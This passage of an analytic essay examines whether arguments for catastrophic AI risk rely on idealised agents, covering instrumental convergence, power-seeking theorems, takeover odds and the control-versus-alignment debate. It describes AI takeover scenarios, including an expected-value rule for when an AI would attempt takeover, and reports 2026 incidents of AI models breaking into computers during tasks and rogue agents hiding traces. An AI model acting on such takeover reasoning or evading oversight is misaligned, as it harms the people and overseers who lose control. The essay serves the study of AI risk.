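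Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the six were 80% likely, the conclusion would be about 26% likely, and halving any one of those probabilities would halve that figure. An idealisation can therefore matter a lot even if only one premise depends on it.

### Wanting power and wanting all of it

The premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad divides into three claims:

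- Goal realisation: some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, and evidence for weaker claims about how agents pursue goals doesn't establish it. Very few people seek power over the whole world. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

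A person might decide against seeking world power because they care about others, or because they would almost certainly fail. An ideal agent could care about others as easily as a limited one. But an agent that knows everything, plans without using any resources and never wears out would be much less likely to fail, so the idealisations remove most of the practical reasons for restraint.

### The premises one by one

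Nobody can build an ideal agent, so the premise about possibility can only concern limited ones. The premise about incentives doesn't need an ideal agent either. Machines that pursue goals save people the work of planning, so people want them. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that people want machines that pursue goals without limit. Maximising utility exactly takes too much computation, so she calls every real goal-directed system a "pseudo-agent". Her examples range from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. If systems near the mining-empire end are hard to use safely, most buyers will choose much less goal-directed ones. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

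Alignment is difficult because developers are limited. With perfect information and free computation, they could check everything a network had learned. But the idealisation affects how badly misaligned a goal must be for the risk argument to work. In Thorstad's example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one whose other goals could come to outweigh that concern.

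Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single value, such as boredom, out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving the nose out of a face ruins it too, but AI image generators almost never leave it out. Her analogy works best for a system that produces typical examples of what it has learned. A system that searches for the highest-scoring future might instead find one that scores well only because its learned values are wrong about it. This becomes more likely the harder the system can search, so limited computation offers some protection against small errors in an AI's goals.

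Power-seeking in the ordinary sense doesn't require an ideal agent. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers several kinds of imperfect decision-maker, and OpenAI's agents gained access and allies while badly misunderstanding their situation. Disempowerment requires AI that is more capable than its opponents, but it needn't be perfect. For example, chess programs beat every human player although nobody has solved chess.

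Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends mostly on values. Thorstad mentions philosophers who would deny that it is one, for example because they see no loss in future people never existing. Upkeep affects only what kind of catastrophe is possible. As Cotra pointed out, an AI's need for human labour protects people better against extinction than against being ruled.

| Premise | Perfect information? | Free computation? | Freedom from upkeep? | What it needs |
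|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | No | No | No | Affordable systems that plan well enough to matter |
| Incentives | No | No | No | Buyers who gain by handing over planning |
| Alignment difficulty | No | No, though it makes small errors more dangerous | No | Developers who can't fully control or check what a system learns |
| Power-seeking | Only in the original theorems | Only in the original theorems | Only in the resource model | Goals that power would serve, and no strong aversion to seeking it |
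| Disempowerment | No | No | No, if people keep working for the AI | AI more capable than those who oppose it |
| Catastrophe | No | No | Only for extinction | A judgement about what would be lost |

No premise strictly needs an ideal agent. The idealisations matter most in the step from goal pursuit to catastrophic goal pursuit, because they make total power look easy to get. Grace points out that taking over the universe would help her search for romance if it took no effort or resources. She spends no time on it because it would be extremely difficult and take vast resources. An AI might find it easier than she would, but the question is whether it would be so much easier that a plan that is laughable for her would be the best one for the AI.

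### Objections that apply even to ideal agents

Some objections to the theorems have nothing to do with ignorance, computation or wear. Thorstad objects that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs, which he calls "premise shifting". Turner and colleagues show that avoiding shutdown serves most goals. That helps explain why an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to. An agent can also gain POWER for a harmless purpose, such as saving whales.

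Tarsney likewise notes that one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. The example depends on the friends being willing to give way. When agents want different things and insist on them, one agent's power usually limits another's.

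Thorstad next objects that developers could easily fix the problem the theorems describe. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has more states than the world outside, then under most goals the agent does best by entering it, just as it did best by shutting down in the earlier example with five shutdown states.

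If defenders of the theorems accept this, developers can make an AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. If they reply that a clever agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, they can no longer infer from the number of states that it would avoid shutdown. This is a serious problem for the counting argument. Dreamland may still not be a practical solution, because an AI counting sheep there would use electricity and might want to secure its power supply before entering.

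Thorstad also calls the permutations "motivationally inert". He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. There are 24 ways to arrange the values he gives these four outcomes, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. This doesn't mean he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because the process that formed his values didn't pick an arrangement at random.

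Whether training forms an AI's values as reliably is an empirical question, and Thorstad's evidence is fairly weak. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible reasons. Thorstad's 2024 paper also describes a "wise fool problem", which is that many models assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. But the same paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. An AI model may be able to explain why breaking into a company's computers is wrong and still do it during a task, as several did in 2026.

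In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts the idealised agent and asks what it would do if its desires were random. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that keep more options open. These biases can conflict, as he explains in an online discussion of a draft. An action that opens up more choices later is part of more plans, which counts in its favour, but it also makes the future less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion. It is also not obvious that disempowering people would keep the agent's options open, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

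One critic objected that Gallow's method can understate convergence because it compares individual plans. Suppose 99 out of 100 plans begin with improving technology. If desires are random, each plan is equally likely to be the best, but the best plan begins with improving technology 99% of the time. Both calculations are correct, but the second is closer to what Bostrom meant by convergence.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, goal preservation doesn't belong on Bostrom's list for either ideal or limited agents.

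### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. If a position expands this range in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, almost every agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

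Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening up others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

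| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Content with only one | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please wants power to get the one thing it likes. Nobody can tell which kind of power an AI would prefer without knowing something about its goals.

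Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because it includes every other kind of power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of getting near-absolute power, unless the agent expects to do well anyway or would have to give up a lot to try. It may predict little in a world of many competing agents where none can hope to dominate.

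His agents maximise expected utility and know the probabilities, so the proofs still rely on computation being free. The conclusion seems fairly robust to dropping that assumption, though, because even a poor planner can see that being able to do anything would be useful.

### How often a limited agent would be in that position

Suppose total power is worth 100 to an agent, a failed takeover is worth 0, and continuing to work with people is worth v. The agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above v%. An AI that can get 60% of what it wants by cooperating needs a chance above 60%, while one that can get only 5% needs a chance above 5%. If a takeover had five stages and each AI had a 70% chance of completing each stage, its overall chance would be about 17%, so only the second AI should attempt it.

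Grace gives several reasons to think that an AI only somewhat cleverer than people would have poor odds. A Stone Age genius might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from other people's accumulated work. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Intelligence also seems to bring only modest advantages within a society. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000–18,500 a year more than average. An AI would also need people's permission to do things such as own property or hold a job, and its earnings would normally go to its owner.

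Much of this concerns a single AI, but companies run many copies at once, which Grace allows for. She thinks a group of AIs slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but a group as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another. So near-absolute power is probably out of reach for almost any individual system for now, but large groups of AIs could gain it as their share of the world's thinking grows, and a patient enough AI might wait for that.

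### Dangers that only limited agents pose

An agent acts on the odds it believes it has. Suppose its true chance of success is 5%, and it will try only if it believes the chance is at least 50%. An agent with perfect information never tries, but a limited agent tries whenever it overestimates its chances enough to reach that threshold. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making this mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents will try, and with 10,000 agents it is almost certain. The agents that act will tend to be the most mistaken, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

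If each such attempt has a 5% chance of success, an average of 19 will fail before one succeeds. Each failure could do serious harm, for instance by shutting down a hospital or a power grid. But failures also warn people, whereas a perfectly informed agent would wait for the right moment and give no warning.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists who are sceptical of catastrophic scenarios, point out in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that people have already noticed "rogue" agents that were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is encouraging, but an early warning helps only if people fix the underlying problem. If developers remove only the systems they catch, the ones that remain will increasingly be those that hide well.

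The gradual automation that Ngo described is a slower danger that also comes from an AI's limits, because only an AI that needs maintenance has to replace its human workers before turning on them. Companies may well build the replacements for ordinary commercial reasons. People would lose bargaining power with each job they handed over, even if no AI planned it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes part of this process. If a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, that person tends to start approving them without scrutiny, or the company loses business to a less safe competitor that doesn't require approval.

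They still expect people to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. This prediction depends on AI continuing to make mistakes that people can catch. As systems become more reliable, the commercial reason to keep people involved weakens, whether or not their goals are any safer.

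### Whether the idealised picture misdirects attention

Grace objects that the standard argument would also imply that corporations will destroy humanity. They too pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. Anyone who answers that corporations are made of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough, has to add the missing condition to the argument and show that AI meets it. Grace considers AI risk a reasonable concern but sees no way to conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

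Some of her alternative scenarios no longer look likely. In one, most demand is for tools like image generators and few systems try to achieve anything in the world, but companies have since put great effort into building agents. Another scenario, however, describes much of today's AI use fairly well, apart from the incidents of 2026. In it, AI systems pursue many different goals within ordinary limits and rarely do anything shocking.

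Narayanan and Kapoor object to the focus on intelligence. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence assume highly capable AI will inevitably become powerful, and so concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from becoming powerful. They suggest borrowing from other kinds of engineering, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires and installing automatic cut-offs. They say a system that took instructions too literally would reveal this early, because a robot that stole paperclips from a shop would never get control of a factory.

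The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also includes a testable prediction, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction has held so far for forecasting, but only narrowly, since the best bots caught up with professional forecasters in 2026.

After that year's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. They still think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. The incidents partly support this view, because known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. However, keeping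 capability separate from power requires companies to maintain that separation even when ending it is profitable.

### Whether the limits only delay the same outcome

In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is an ordinary technology, *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes it comparable to earlier inventions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI would spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that control can be enough without alignment.

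*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares instrumental goals to refuelling. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel. The comparison fits limited agents better than ideal ones, because a car that never ran low on fuel would never have to stop for it. It supports the view that removing the idealisations preserves many convergent goals and adds a few. It doesn't show how far agents would go to achieve them, since most drivers who need fuel buy it rather than steal it.

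The limits are also changing at different speeds. AI systems are quickly getting better at planning and at understanding their situation, while robots that could run the supply chain are much further behind. An AI that needs people's labour could be delayed for years or decades, during which people could improve alignment and control methods. The delay would help much less if people used it mainly to build the robots.

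Some limits won't disappear with progress. Chaotic systems will stay unpredictable, and an AI may always face rivals about as capable as itself, which would prevent it from gaining near-absolute power. But those rivals might be other AIs, in which case people could lose most of their power even if no single system gained all of it.
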